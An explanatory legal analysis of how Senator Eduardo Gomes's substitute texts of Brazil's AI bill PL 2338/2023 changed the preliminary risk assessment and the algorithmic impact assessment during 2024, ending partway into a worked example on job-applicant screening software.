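# Preliminary risk assessment and algorithmic impact assessment in Eduardo Gomes's text of Brazil's AI bill

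## What are the two assessments, and how did they enter Gomes's text?

Bill No. 2338 of 2023 (PL 2338/2023, from *projeto de lei*) is a proposed general law on artificial intelligence in Brazil. The Senate approved it on 10 December 2024 and later sent it to the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house of Congress. Under the bill, the duties of a company or public body grow with the risk of its AI system. The bill uses two assessments to work out that risk. The preliminary assessment (*avaliação preliminar*) sorts a system by risk before anyone sells or uses it. The algorithmic impact assessment (*avaliação de impacto algorítmico*) examines how a high-risk system affects people's fundamental rights, and how to prevent or repair the harm.

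When a Brazilian bill is in committee, a member serving as rapporteur (*relator*) studies it, gives an opinion on every amendment and recommends approval or rejection. The rapporteur may also propose a substitute text (*substitutivo*), which replaces the bill's entire wording. If more amendments arrive after the report, the rapporteur rules on them in a supplementary opinion (*complementação de voto*), often with a revised substitute attached. Senator Eduardo Gomes was rapporteur for PL 2338/2023, first in the Senate's temporary committee on artificial intelligence (CTIA) and then on the Senate floor. "Gomes's text" is therefore a series of documents, and both assessments changed across them.

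### First classify, then study the effects

Gomes defined both terms in the supplementary opinion (*Complementação de Voto*) of 4 July 2024. The preliminary assessment is a self-assessment, made before a system goes on the market or into use, that classifies the system's degree of risk and so determines which obligations apply. The algorithmic impact assessment analyzes the system's impact on fundamental rights and includes measures to prevent, mitigate and reverse negative effects and to strengthen positive ones.

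Under the July text, a company that wants software to filter job applications first compares the intended use with the bill's list of high-risk purposes. Candidate screening is on the list, so the system counts as high-risk and an impact assessment must follow. That assessment would cover, for instance, whether the filter could exclude older applicants and how to prevent it. A company that uses AI to sort its own stock photographs would normally stop after the first step.

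The parties that build or use a system carry out the preliminary assessment themselves, classifying its risk by the bill's criteria and good practice. The regulator may later reclassify the system after giving notice and hearing the party's defence, and it may order an impact assessment if it gives reasons. If the regulator does neither, a system that its developer has wrongly placed below high risk never undergoes the impact assessment. The preliminary assessment was compulsory in July but optional by the time the Senate voted.

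### The risk levels

Gomes named two levels in the July text, excessive risk and high risk, and left all other systems without a label.

The text prohibits AI systems that pose excessive risk, and an impact assessment cannot make them legal. Nobody may develop or use autonomous weapons, or systems that predict from a person's character or past behaviour whether that person will commit a crime. Public authorities may not give people a universal score for their social behaviour and use it, illegitimately or disproportionately, to control access to services. Real-time remote biometric identification in public places is also on the prohibited list, but four exceptions make the rule closer to a conditional permission than a ban for the police: criminal investigations with a judge's prior authorisation, searches for victims and missing people, certain offenders caught in the act, and the recapture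 of fugitives or execution of court orders.

The high-risk list has thirteen entries, including recruitment and the management of workers, decisions on access to schools, and eligibility for essential services such as social assistance. The entry on recruitment applies without conditions. Other entries depend on a judgement. For example, an AI system that helps doctors with diagnosis is high-risk only when it poses a relevant risk to people's physical and mental integrity, and a similar condition applies to autonomous vehicles in public spaces. In those cases, the party that would bear the heavier duties is also the first to decide whether the risk is "relevant".

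Part of this conditional wording was new in July. Gomes partly accepted amendments from Senators Izalci Lucas, Carlos Portinho and Vanderlan Cardoso, so that classification would consider the likelihood and severity of adverse effects. He also narrowed the entry on automated content recommendation to cases with relevant risks to the foundations of the law, such as human rights and the democratic process. He said he revised the categories to avoid placing whole sectors under the stricter rules, in favour of a "pro-innovation" approach. He had already agreed to remove systems that evaluate a person's capacity for debt from the high-risk list, after an amendment by Senator Carlos Viana, and in July he deleted a leftover reference to them.

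Regulators could add to the list after weighing the probability and severity of harm and applying at least one of twelve criteria, including the number of people affected, the effect on vulnerable groups, and how hard the damage is to reverse. One criterion, which covers the likely benefits and the safeguards already in place, can count in a system's favour. Any addition would require public participation and an analysis of its regulatory impact.

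People who deal with systems outside both levels still have the right to know that they are interacting with AI, the right to privacy and the right to protection from unlawful discrimination. If such a system has "relevant legal effects", meaning negative legal consequences for fundamental rights and freedoms, the people affected can also demand an explanation, contest the result and ask for human review. These rights overlap with those attached to high-risk systems, but the duty to make an impact assessment depends only on the high-risk classification.

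### Regulated parties and authorities

The bill's term for those it regulates is "AI agents", an awkward phrase now that the same words usually mean software that acts on its own. They are people and organisations, public or private, and "regulated parties" is the clearer name. Gomes distinguished three roles:

- A developer builds a system, or commissions one, in order to market it or use it in a service under its own name or brand.
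- A distributor makes a system available for somebody else to operate.
- A deployer (*aplicador*) uses a system in its own name or for its own benefit, which can include configuring it or supplying it with data.

If a hospital buys a diagnostic tool through a reseller, the software firm is the developer, the reseller is the distributor and the hospital is the deployer. A bank that builds a tool for its own services may be both developer and deployer. The developer's status is the same whether the system is free or paid for. The July text excludes some uses from the law, chiefly private non-economic use by individuals, systems exclusively for national defence, and research and testing that stays off the market.

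Supervision belongs to a network called the SIA, the national system for AI regulation and governance. The competent authority, a federal body with technical and decision-making autonomy, issues general rules and coordinates the other members. The sectoral authorities are the existing federal regulators of particular fields. They settle the technical questions of AI in their own markets, specify which uses there count as high-risk, and receive the impact assessments. A bank and a hospital could in practice face different detailed lists of high-risk uses under the same law. The competent authority combines the sectoral lists and publishes them. Gomes wrote into the definition that there is no hierarchy between these bodies, so the competent authority cannot simply give a sectoral regulator orders.

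### The jurists' draft

Gomes inherited the two assessments. In 2022 the Senate's president set up a commission of jurists to help prepare a substitute text on AI, which delivered a draft bill with its final report. Senator Rodrigo Pacheco used much of that draft in PL 2338/2023, as Gomes recounts in his report of 7 June 2024, printed in Senado Federal's *Pauta da 16ª Reunião* (2024), the agenda for a CTIA meeting. The Senate created the CTIA on 15 August 2023, at Pacheco's request, to examine the bills on AI. Two days later its chair, Carlos Viana, named Gomes rapporteur.

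The 2023 bill already contained both assessments. Its third chapter covered risk categories and the preliminary assessment for identifying them, and its fourth included the algorithmic impact assessment among the governance rules. The bill regulated suppliers and operators, whereas Gomes's July text regulates developers, distributors and deployers.

Nine other bills reached the committee alongside Pacheco's. Four of the older ones, including PL 21/2020 from the Chamber of Deputies, had six to ten articles each and consisted mainly of principles and guidelines for public policy. According to the Senado Federal's agenda, Gomes recommended approving PL 2338/2023 in the form of his substitute and treating the other nine as superseded. This kept the jurists' risk-based structure as the basis for later work on the bill.

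### The versions of 2024

All the dates below except the first come from Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023*, the official record of the bill's progress. That record has no separate entry for Gomes's preliminary text.

- 24 April: Gomes presents a preliminary text. The record of that day's committee meeting mentions only correspondence received.
- 7 June: Gomes files his first formal report, with a substitute text. It covers the six amendments then before him.
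- 18 June: He files a new report, accepting sixteen amendments in full and thirteen in part. Senators Fabiano Contarato and Weverton ask for time to study it, and the committee approves further public hearings.
- 4 July: He reads a supplementary opinion, with the July text attached. Five days later the committee postpones its decision.
- 28 November: He reads another supplementary opinion, with the November text. The record lists two versions for that day, and the one he read out partly accepts six more amendments than the other.
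- 3 December: He files a further supplementary opinion, a day after senators submitted 47 new amendments. The committee puts off its meeting.
- 5 December: The CTIA approves the substitute, after one last supplementary opinion from Gomes that accepts one more amendment.
- 10 December: The full Senate approves the substitute, with a change of wording in Article 44. Four senators are on record as voting against.

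The committee held hearings on the two assessments before the July text. On 1 July it heard speakers on risk categories and the preliminary assessment, most of them from business associations and companies. Digital rights and transparency groups spoke on 2 July. The last hearing, on 3 July, covered the algorithmic impact assessment, with speakers from the banking federation Febraban, Google Brasil and several start-ups, as well as musicians and writers. Gomes read his supplementary opinion on 4 July. Senators had submitted 26 amendments on 3 July alone, which left little time to work through them.

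The lists of amendments also show when Gomes changed his position on the impact assessment. In July he rejected all six amendments he had grouped under that heading: three by Senator Marcos Pontes, two by Laércio Oliveira and one by Marcos Rogério. All six were still rejected on 28 November. On 3 December, in the last week of committee work and two days before the vote, he accepted five of them in part and continued to reject one of Oliveira's, according to Senado Federal's record. The lists don't show how much of each proposal he adopted.

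Senators filed 45 more amendments on the floor. The senator who had filed 14 of them withdrew those, and Gomes recommended rejecting the other 31. The Senate then adopted the substitute with only the adjustment to Article 44.

### In the Chamber of Deputies

The Senate sent the bill to the Chamber on 17 March 2025. The Chamber is the revising house, so if the deputies amend the text, it returns to the Senate. The rapporteur in the Chamber is Aguinaldo Ribeiro, of the Progressistas (PP) party.

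On 9 June 2026 the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, postponed the vote. Lins (2026), in *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*, reported that Motta said the Chamber was still drafting its text and that progress depended on prior talks with the Senate. The unfinished text was Ribeiro's report, according to Correio do Povo's *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana*. By mid-July the vote had been delayed until after that year's elections, according to Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026). PB Agora's *Aguinaldo defende protagonismo do Brasil na nova economia digital* (2026) confirmed in August that Ribeiro was still in charge of the bill during the campaign.

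In November 2026, after the elections, the press still treated the bill as pending. Caldero (2026), in *Brazil's AI Bill and News Copyright*, reported on 5 November that it was in the Chamber. Prado (2026), in *Deputado que relatou incentivos bilionários atua para enfraquecer PL das Big Techs*, still described Ribeiro as the AI bill's rapporteur on 27 November. That article is mainly about a separate bill on competition in digital markets, and the 1 December vote it announced was on that bill.

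Prado also reported that Deputy Ribeiro favours more flexible obligations for the AI sector. Humberto Ribeiro, director of the campaign group Sleeping Giants Brasil, accused the deputy of trying to hollow out AI regulation. This accusation comes from an opponent and does not establish whether or how the deputy's report will change either assessment. If the Chamber adopts any changes he makes to the assessments, those changes will go back to the Senate, which approved Gomes's version.

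## Is the preliminary risk assessment compulsory?

The preliminary risk assessment is not compulsory for most AI systems in either the November text or the Senate text. But developers of general-purpose and generative AI must carry it out, and an authority can demand one from other companies.

### From "must" to "may"

Under Article 12 of the July text, developers and deployers *deverão* (must) carry out a preliminary assessment before a system reaches the market or anyone uses it. The November text changes the verb to *poderá* (may), so a regulated party can choose whether to carry one out.

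The November text also dropped a record-keeping duty. Gomes's July text had required regulated parties to keep every preliminary assessment from the previous five years, whatever level of risk it found, so that they could account for their decisions. This mattered most for systems that a company had placed below high risk. Suppose a clinic decided that its diagnostic software posed no "relevant" risk to patients. The July text would have required a documented assessment that a regulator could examine years later, whereas Article 12 of the November text doesn't require the clinic to write anything down.

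Even the July duty had limits, since sectoral authorities could simplify or waive it for certain cases within the competent authority's general rules.

In November, Gomes also made the assessment lighter, defining it as a "simplified" process that can cover several systems at once. Any regulated party may use it, including distributors, who had no duty to assess under the July version. A new paragraph lets a party ask others in the supply chain for the information it needs, subject to trade secrets. For example, the clinic could ask the software firm how its tool reaches a result, but Article 12 does not require the firm to answer.

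| | July text | November text | Senate text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preliminary assessment | Compulsory for developers and deployers | Optional for regulated parties in general | Optional for regulated parties in general |
| Records under Article 12 | Five years, at every level of risk | No rule | No rule |
| Who can demand an assessment under Article 12 | No separate power | Competent authority and sectoral authorities | Sectoral authority |
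| General-purpose AI | Assessment must cover expected uses | Compulsory, also for generative AI | Compulsory, also for generative AI |
| Trigger for the impact assessment | A high-risk finding in the preliminary assessment | A system or use that is high-risk | A system or use that is high-risk |

### What a company gains from an assessment

Gomes replaced the duty with incentives. An assessment counts as good practice, which may help a company when an authority decides on a sanction. Fines can reach R$50 million per infraction or, for private companies, 2% of the group's revenue in Brazil. Article 50 lists twelve factors for deciding sanctions, including good faith, cooperation and a policy of good practice, but it sets no specific reduction for having done an assessment. The competent authority would have to define and publish the method for setting sanctions.

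The company may also get priority in conformity assessment, in which an accredited body checks whether it follows the required governance measures. Article 34 allows the authorities to accredit such bodies but does not require them to, so this priority is useful only if they do. Finally, the company can use the result of its preliminary assessment as evidence that it meets the law's requirements on safety, transparency and ethics.

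For a borderline product, Article 16 may offer a better reason to do the preliminary assessment. A developer or deployer who believes that a system is not high-risk can petition the authorities and attach the assessment. The clinic could use such a petition to test its interpretation of "relevant" risk before anyone complains. Later regulations would have to set the procedure.

These benefits will appeal mostly to companies that already expect a regulator to look at them. An assessment takes time, and if it finds high risk and the company then does nothing, the document is evidence that the company knew. A company that suspects its system is high-risk therefore has some reason not to assess it.

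### When an authority can insist

A company can choose whether to carry out a preliminary assessment unless an authority requires one. Under the November text, both the competent authority and the sectoral authorities could require a company to carry out an assessment or hand over an existing one, while respecting trade secrets. Under the Senate text, only the sectoral authority has this power. Where an economic activity has no regulator of its own, the competent authority fills that role under Article 47.

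In all three versions, the competent authority, working with the sectoral authorities, decides whether to move a system to another risk level or order an impact assessment. The November and Senate texts make the ANPD, Brazil's data protection authority, the competent authority. A health regulator could therefore demand the clinic's preliminary assessment and disagree with it, but under Article 12 the ANPD would have to order any reclassification. The two would have to cooperate because neither outranks the other.

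### The exception for general-purpose and generative AI

Article 29 of the November text requires developers of general-purpose and generative AI systems to carry out a preliminary assessment to identify the expected levels of risk. They must consider the uses they can reasonably expect and the criteria for high risk. The bill defines a general-purpose system as one that is based on a model trained on large-scale data and can perform a wide variety of tasks. Generative AI produces or significantly modifies text, images, audio, video or software code.

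Part of this rule dates from July, when every developer had to carry out a preliminary assessment and Gomes required developers of general-purpose AI to include expected uses in theirs. Once the bill dropped the requirement for all developers, the one for general-purpose AI needed its own article. The November version referred developers to the wrong chapter for the high-risk criteria, and the Senate text corrects this error.

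If the developer of a language model can reasonably expect customers to use it both to draft letters and to rank job applicants, its preliminary assessment must cover both uses. Another company that builds a recruitment product on the model may skip its own preliminary assessment, but the impact assessment rules still apply to it because recruitment is on the high-risk list.

The compulsory assessment must also identify any "systemic risk", meaning potential harm from these systems that would significantly affect individual and social fundamental rights. Gomes described this concept as a filter for additional obligations, and applying the filter requires assessing the system first. If a system poses systemic risk, Article 30 requires its developer to document tests and remaining risks and to publish a summary of the training data, among other things.

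The same reasoning would support a compulsory assessment for high-risk systems, whose obligations also depend on their classification. However, Article 14 lists the high-risk purposes, so a company can often find its product's purpose there, whereas systemic risk has only a general definition.

The exception survived the last round of amendments. Senado Federal's *Reunião 05/12/2024* (2024), the minutes of the meeting at which the CTIA approved the bill, records that Gomes rejected four proposals to limit the rules for general-purpose and generative AI. He replied that the text already made clear that these rules applied to systems with systemic risk. This is true of Article 30, but the assessment in Article 29 applies to all general-purpose and generative AI systems. However, Article 33 allows the competent authority, together with the other SIA bodies, to simplify or waive the obligations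 according to the risk.

### Gomes's reasons for the change

In the November opinion, Gomes defended the preliminary assessment but later made it optional. Amendment 135, from Senator Mecias de Jesus, would have deleted the section containing Article 12. Gomes described the amendment as removing the requirement to assess a system before it reaches the market, and rejected it because he considered the procedure important for categorising risk.

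The two changes would have had different effects, because deleting the section would also have removed the power to reclassify systems, which Gomes kept. Still, if classification depends on the assessment, that is a reason to require companies to do it as well as to keep it in the bill.

Gomes attributed the change to his partial acceptance of Amendment 146, from Senator Mara Gabrilli, but his own summary of the amendment mentions no request to make the assessment optional. According to the summary, Gabrilli mainly wanted changes for the health sector. For Article 12, she proposed a streamlined procedure for accepting foreign authorities' analyses as part of the preliminary assessment. She also wanted patient monitoring exempted from the ban on remote biometrics, and a single report for serious incidents in regulated sectors.

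Article 12 of the November text does not mention foreign analyses. If the summary is complete, Gomes changed the article for Gabrilli in a way she had not requested and left out the change she had requested. He gave the same explanation in his other version of the November opinion. In both versions, he added that the change gave precedence to the sectoral authorities.

He also presented the optional assessment as an "accountability" measure. That is hard to reconcile with the removal of the five-year records, which the July text had required for accountability.

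In the November opinion, Gomes argued more broadly that regulation should work more after the fact (*ex post*) and much less in advance (*ex ante*). He wanted regulators to adapt the high-risk classification through secondary rules, with strong duties to account for their decisions. He contrasted this with Europe's precautionary approach, which he said critics had faulted as disproportionate and static, citing Mario Draghi's 2024 work. On 5 December he added that a closed list would unfairly favour companies whose risky uses nobody had thought to list.

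This is a good argument for updating the list, but it does little to justify making self-assessment optional. A company can check today's list before launching a product even if regulators might change it next year. Gomes also did not apply the preference throughout, since the November text still requires the impact assessment before a high-risk system goes on the market.

Gomes gave his plainest explanation on 5 December. According to Senado Federal, he rejected Amendments 171, 176, 182 and 195 because he had already relaxed the rules on both assessments considerably, to respect and encourage economic freedom. As an example, he cited the preliminary assessment, which had changed from a compulsory procedure to a good practice. Congresso em Foco's *Comissão do Senado vota regulação da inteligência artificial nesta terça* similarly reported that Gomes had changed points that raised costs for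 business.

The concern about cost is reasonable, because the July text required an assessment even for a system that sorts a company's stock photographs. But the November opinion contains no estimate of the cost, and the July text already allowed a narrower solution, in which sectoral authorities could exempt trivial systems and keep the duty for the others.

### Amendment 171 and the conflict with Article 25

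The option in Article 12 to skip the preliminary assessment does not fit well with Article 25, whose first paragraph requires developers of high-risk systems to share both their preliminary assessment and their impact assessment with the authorities. A developer who has lawfully skipped the preliminary assessment has none to share.

In *Emenda Nº* 171, filed on 2 December 2024, Senator Mecias de Jesus called the text ambiguous for this reason. He proposed adding the words "of a voluntary nature" to Article 12 and removing the preliminary assessment from the duty to share. He also proposed deleting the paragraph that lets sectoral authorities simplify or waive the assessment, arguing that a voluntary step does not require a waiver.

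Besides loosening the rules, Mecias de Jesus's amendment would have stated in the paragraph on reclassification that the competent authority could order a preliminary assessment as well as an impact assessment. The November text already allowed authorities to require a preliminary assessment elsewhere in Article 12, so this would mainly have made the power more explicit.

Gomes rejected the amendment along with the three others, saying he had relaxed the rules enough. That addresses the request for lighter duties, but Gomes did not resolve the contradiction that Mecias de Jesus had also pointed out.

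The conflict remains in the Senate text. Article 12 retains both the option and the waiver, but Article 25 still requires developers of high-risk systems to share the preliminary assessment, now with the sectoral authority. A separate rule on publishing public bodies' preliminary assessments also presupposes that those bodies have made them.

Article 25 might require a developer to share a preliminary assessment only if one exists, or its duty to share might make the assessment compulsory in practice for every developer of a high-risk system. The first reading fits the word "may" and Gomes's stated intention better. The second gives full effect to Article 25, but a developer would learn of the duty to assess only after concluding that the system is high-risk. The article leaves the details of sharing to regulation, which could settle which reading applies.

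### Can a company avoid the impact assessment by not checking?

Skipping the optional preliminary assessment no longer legally exempts a company from the impact assessment, even if the company never finds out whether its system is high-risk. The July text required an impact assessment whenever the preliminary assessment had found the system to be high-risk. In November, Gomes changed the text to require one whenever the system or its use is high-risk, as the Senate text does.

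The later versions are stricter on this point. Under the July wording, a company that had wrongly classified its recruitment software could argue that it owed no impact assessment until an authority reclassified the system. It cannot argue this under the November wording, because recruitment is on the list. The company must do the impact assessment even if it did the preliminary assessment badly or not at all, and it risks a sanction if it fails to comply.

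The reply is weaker where classification requires judgement, as in deciding whether the clinic's diagnostic software meets the condition of "relevant" risk. The November text also excludes any system that serves as an intermediate technology without influencing a decision, or that performs a narrow procedural task. A company has to examine its system to know whether these conditions apply. It may do so informally, or decide the answer is obvious, and leave no record in either case.

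Enforcement is another difficulty. The July version required all developers to share their preliminary assessments with the authorities, under rules to be set by regulation. From the November version on, only developers of high-risk systems had this duty. An authority can still demand an assessment from a company that considers its system harmless, but it first needs a reason to examine that system. The reason may be a serious incident or an anonymous complaint, so people may already have been harmed.

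Wrong classification also does more harm to affected people under the later texts. In November Gomes removed "relevant legal effects" as a separate ground for demanding an explanation or human review, saying that this would strengthen risk-based regulation and legal certainty. These rights now depend on the high-risk classification alone. If a company fails to recognise that its system is high-risk, a rejected job applicant may have to show that it is before using any of these rights.

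The problem can return after a system is in use. The bill treats a deployer who changes a system's purpose as its developer. Senado Federal records that Gomes refused to weaken this rule on 5 December, because a new purpose can by itself change the level of risk. A shop that adapts its sales chatbot to rank job applicants would take on a developer's duties for a high-risk system, but Article 12 does not oblige it to check the classification before making the change.

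### Industry and civil society

Some opponents objected to the whole design of the bill. In an opinion on the July text, the Brazilian lawyers' institute IAB called the bill's model extremely complex and deeply technical, and listed the preliminary assessment as one of its parts. The institute wanted the law to regulate uses of AI through general principles, with quick enforcement and guarantees for users. Making the assessment optional reduces the complexity but leaves regulators with less information for the quick enforcement the institute wanted.

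Business opinion seems to have shifted during the final week, at least by Gomes's account. Before the committee meeting planned for 3 December, Brasil de Fato reported that the National Confederation of Industry (CNI), Google and Meta were resisting the bill. Two days later, according to Senado Federal, Gomes thanked the CNI for indicating its "convergence" with the text, along with recommendations. He also named the banking federation Febraban, the São Paulo industry federation Fiesp and the health confederation CNSaúde as supporters.

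Gomes named the digital rights coalition Coalizão Direitos na Rede as a civil-society supporter of his text, even though the text had made the preliminary assessment optional. But the coalition could have backed the bill as a compromise and still preferred a compulsory assessment, since the bill was long and also covered copyright, workers and the powers of regulators.

After the Senate vote, FIEMG (2025), the industry federation of Minas Gerais, described the preliminary provisions of the approved text as a rights-based model of regulation. Gomes had promoted the November version as "even more pro-innovation". Article 12 partly supports both descriptions because it leaves the first decision about risk to the company but lets an authority reopen it later.

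## Who must carry out an algorithmic impact assessment, and what must it contain?

The Senate text requires the developer or deployer that puts a high-risk system on the market to carry out the algorithmic impact assessment. The assessment must cover at least the risks and benefits for fundamental rights, the measures that reduce the risks, and how well those measures work. The 2023 bill required far more detail and imposed the duty regardless of who had put the system on the market.

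### The method in the 2023 bill

*Bill of Law No. 2.338/23* (2023), an English translation by the law firm Campos Thomaz Advogados, sets out the original rules in five articles. Suppliers and operators both had to carry out an impact assessment once the preliminary assessment had classified a system as high-risk. They had to assign it to a professional or team with technical, scientific and legal knowledge and "functional independence", a term the bill did not define. A supplier could probably use its own staff, because a separate rule let the authority decide when outsiders had to do the assessment.

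The work had four stages: preparation, identification of the risks, mitigation and monitoring. The assessors had to consider and record at least:

- the known and foreseeable risks at the time of development, and others they could reasonably expect
- the benefits
- the likelihood of harm, including the number of people it could affect
- the severity of harm, including the effort needed to reduce it
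- the logic by which the system operates
- tests and their results, especially on discrimination
- training and awareness-raising about the risks
- the mitigation measures, the remaining risk and the justification for it
- how the public, and potential users above all, would learn of the remaining risks

In his July text, Gomes replaced the four stages, most of this list and the rule on the assessors' qualifications with one sentence, which sets the same minimum content as the Senate text. For a tool that filters CVs, the 2023 bill would have required an estimate of how many applicants an error could affect and a justification of any remaining risk. The July text includes neither requirement, although a careful assessor would probably cover both.

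In July, Gomes said he had left out very prescriptive provisions because they could make the law rigid. That concern is fair for technical standards, which change quickly, but less convincing for the severity of harm or the number of people affected, which matter for almost any system.

Regulators can restore much of the detail. The competent authority sets general criteria for the assessment, following guidelines from CRIA, a council where regulators cooperate. Sectoral authorities add their own criteria. Article 18 of the Senate text also requires developers of high-risk systems to test them, and deployers to document tests and human supervision. A company may therefore have the evidence that the 2023 bill would have required without having to put it in the impact assessment.

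A deployer could argue that the minimum content requirements apply only to developers, because they appear in the sentence that requires developers to share their assessments with the authorities. Even if that were right, the deployer's assessment would still have to meet the bill's general definition of an impact assessment.

### Developers, deployers and the market

Article 25 of the July text required both the developer and the deployer of a high-risk system to carry out the assessment. On 11 June 2024, Senator Oliveira had proposed limiting the duty to "suppliers and/or developers" in *Emenda (ao PL 2338/2023)*. Senator de Jesus proposed the same wording the next day in *Emenda (ao PL 2338/2023)*, with an almost identical justification.

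Both senators argued that a double duty would create too much bureaucracy. They said deployers may lack the developers' technical knowledge and full information about risk, which is often a protected trade secret. As a fallback, they suggested limiting a deployer's responsibility to the modifications it makes, but only in their justifications, not in the wording they proposed for Article 25.

The argument is strong for a system's internal workings, because a hospital cannot easily examine training data that its supplier keeps secret. But the supplier may not know how the hospital uses the result, for instance whether a doctor checks it or which patients wait longer because of a low score. The hospital can make these decisions without modifying the software, so even the fallback would have left them unassessed.

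Gomes (2024) summarised the two amendments in *Parecer* and listed both as partly accepted on 18 June. The July text still kept both parties under the duty, but it required sectoral authorities to consider each party's role when simplifying assessments. This may be the part he accepted. In July he rejected another proposal, Senator Carlos Portinho's Amendment 116, which would have matched obligations to each party's position in the supply chain.

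By November, Gomes had adopted much the same principle. The new Article 25 requires the developer *or* deployer that introduces or circulates a high-risk system on the market to carry out the algorithmic impact assessment, "considering the role and participation" of that party in the chain. The duty also no longer depends on the preliminary assessment. The Senate kept this wording.

It is unclear whether the article still covers a company that only uses a system it has bought. The bill defines putting a system on the market as first making it available or introducing it to users, whether for a fee or free of charge. A company that buys software for its own staff doesn't offer it to anyone else, so on a literal reading it doesn't have to carry out an assessment.

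The article's wording supports a broader reading. It names deployers, who are by definition users of a system, and that word would have little purpose if the article covered only companies that sell or distribute systems. The article also applies when the system "or its use" is high-risk, and a company's own employees could count as the users to whom it introduces the software.

Article 18 supports the broader reading. It uses the same market wording, yet it requires deployers to check for discrimination in the results of using a system and to document human supervision, duties that make most sense for companies that use the system. Gomes described the November change as allocating duties by role, and he listed no exemption for buyers among the changes. The broader reading is therefore better, but a company facing a fine would have a serious argument against it.

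If the buyer must assess the system, it will need information from the seller. Article 25 lets any party ask others in the chain for the information it needs, subject to trade secrets, but does not expressly require them to answer. Article 18 requires cooperation, including technical access and reasonable help, but only for the obligations in that article. A developer could help a buyer with its bias checks but resist a broader request for information for the buyer's impact assessment. For general-purpose and generative AI that other companies build on, Article 32 adds a continuing duty to cooperate.

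### Before launch and afterwards

The 2023 bill and the July text described the assessment as a continuous process, but their sections on it set no general deadline before launch. Articles 25 and 26 of Gomes's November text require the assessment before the system enters the market and say it must fit the specific context in which the system is introduced. This is one of the few points on which the later versions are stricter.

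The assessment continues throughout the system's life cycle, with periodic updates. Regulators decide how often, but they must require an update whenever the system changes significantly. The bill doesn't specify how large a change must be to count as significant, which will matter for developers who retrain their software every few weeks.

Amendment 167, from Mecias de Jesus, concerned the regulators' freedom to set these rules. Gomes partly accepted it to make the life cycle of high-risk systems one of the limits on that freedom, according to the record of the CTIA's meeting on 5 December (Senado Federal, *Notas Taquigráficas*, 2024). The competent authority must therefore consider the life cycle when it sets criteria and the frequency of updates. The bill defines the life cycle as a series of phases from conception and training to testing, deployment and monitoring.

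The authority would therefore find it harder to justify a single timetable for systems in different phases of their life cycle. Otherwise, the requirement to consider the life cycle is a weak limit on the authority. Sectoral authorities already had to consider it under the July text, as did the competent authority under the 2023 bill when it set the frequency of updates. The life cycle can also justify heavier duties, since retraining is one of its phases and could be a reason for a new assessment.

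A company that discovers an unexpected and relevant risk after launch must report it without waiting for the next update. Gomes's July text required it to inform the authorities and the people affected immediately. The November text requires it to tell the authorities and the other parties in the chain, and to notify affected people "when necessary". The Senate text keeps this approach, but the sectoral authority is the only regulator the company must tell.

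Companies can save some work by combining the assessment with the data-protection impact report that Brazil's data protection law, the LGPD, requires in some cases. The 2023 bill's section on the assessment had no such option. The two documents overlap only partly, because a system can harm people's rights even when it handles their personal data lawfully. For example, a hiring filter may process every CV lawfully and still rank older applicants unfairly.

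### What Gomes relaxed

The July text let sectoral authorities decide when a simplified assessment was enough. From the November text onward, they can make the assessment more flexible, considering the company's context and role and the competent authority's general rules. The new wording is broader, but it probably doesn't allow exemptions, because the bill expressly lets authorities waive the preliminary assessment and the Article 18 measures but has no such provision for the impact assessment. The competent authority, with the other SIA bodies, can also simplify the assessment for certain types of regulated party.

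Gomes also weakened and then removed the rule on irreversible harm. The 2023 bill invoked the precautionary principle for systems that could cause irreversible or hard-to-reverse harm, and required assessors to consider "incipient, incomplete, or speculative evidence". The July text dropped the reference to precaution and kept only incipient evidence, meaning early signs of a problem. The November text left out the whole paragraph, and the Senate did not restore it.

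An assessor may still use early evidence, and a regulator could require its use through the general criteria. Suppose a few small studies suggest that a diagnostic tool misses a disease in one ethnic group. Under the July text, the developer would have had to consider those studies if the resulting harm could be irreversible. Under the Senate text, the developer could wait for better evidence unless a regulator had made a rule requiring otherwise. There was a case for removing the word "speculative", since speculative evidence is a poor basis for a burdensome obligation, but early signs are often the only evidence available before a launch.

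On 5 December, Gomes said he had partly accepted ten amendments to remove "excessive requirements" for carrying out impact assessments. He presented this as a correction, because his earlier opinions hadn't mentioned accepting them. The apparent change of position in the last week was therefore partly a late record of earlier decisions, and some of the cuts were already in the November text. He didn't say which requirements he found excessive, and his list of amendments does little to identify them, since in July he had described three of the ten as amendments on copyright.

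### The stricter rule for public bodies

A public body must carry out an impact assessment before it uses a biometric system to identify people, for example by their faces (Article 22 of Gomes's texts and Article 23 of the Senate text). The 2023 bill instead required the government to first issue a formal regulation with guarantees for the people affected, and barred it from processing data on race, colour or ethnicity unless a law expressly allowed it. Gomes replaced the regulation with the assessment and left out the rule on racial data.

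The rule on biometric identification may fill a gap, because the high-risk list's entry on biometrics covers only systems that recognise emotions. A police force that uses face recognition to find a fugitive might argue that its system is not on the list. The force would still need an assessment, because the rule does not mention the level of risk. However, the rule is in an article about high-risk systems, so a court could limit it to those.

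A public body must stop using any high-risk system if it cannot eliminate or substantially reduce the risks that an assessment has identified. Companies that run public services have the same duty, which comes almost unchanged from the 2023 bill. The article does not specify who decides whether the risks can be eliminated or substantially reduced, so the body that wants to use the system judges this first.

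According to Gomes, Senator Alessandro Vieira's Amendment 12 would have required private companies, too, to withdraw a system if they could not reduce its risk, by moving that rule to Article 25. It would also have let the competent authority require assessments in additional cases. Gomes did not accept the amendment, so Article 25 does not expressly require a private company to withdraw a system in that situation. The company is still bound by the prohibition of unlawful discrimination, and regulators can order measures after a serious incident.

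### Penalties

The articles on the impact assessment contain no penalties of their own, so a company that fails to carry one out faces the bill's general sanctions. The R$50 million ceiling on fines dates from the 2023 bill. According to Campos Thomaz Advogados, that bill also provided for:

- a warning
- publication of the infraction
- exclusion for up to five years from the regulatory sandbox, a supervised scheme for testing new systems
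- partial or total suspension of the system's development, supply or operation
- a ban on processing certain databases

Senator Mara Gabrilli asked Gomes to reword the suspension sanction in his July text, so the text still included it. For a company whose main product is a high-risk system, losing the right to sell it could cost more than the fine. Gomes also specified in July that the sanctions would take effect later than the rest of the chapter on supervision, to give businesses time to adapt.

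Some companies worried about being punished twice for the same mistake. Oliveira and Mecias de Jesus proposed amendments to stop authorities from combining the bill's sanctions with those of data protection or consumer law for the same conduct. Gomes rejected them, so a badly assessed system could lead to proceedings under more than one law.

### An example: software that screens job applicants

A supermarket chain buys software that scores job applications and passes the highest-scoring ones to recruiters. Under the National Congress text that the Senate approved, this use is high-risk. The exception for narrow procedural tasks might cover a tool that only converts CVs to a standard format, but not one whose scores influence who gets an interview.

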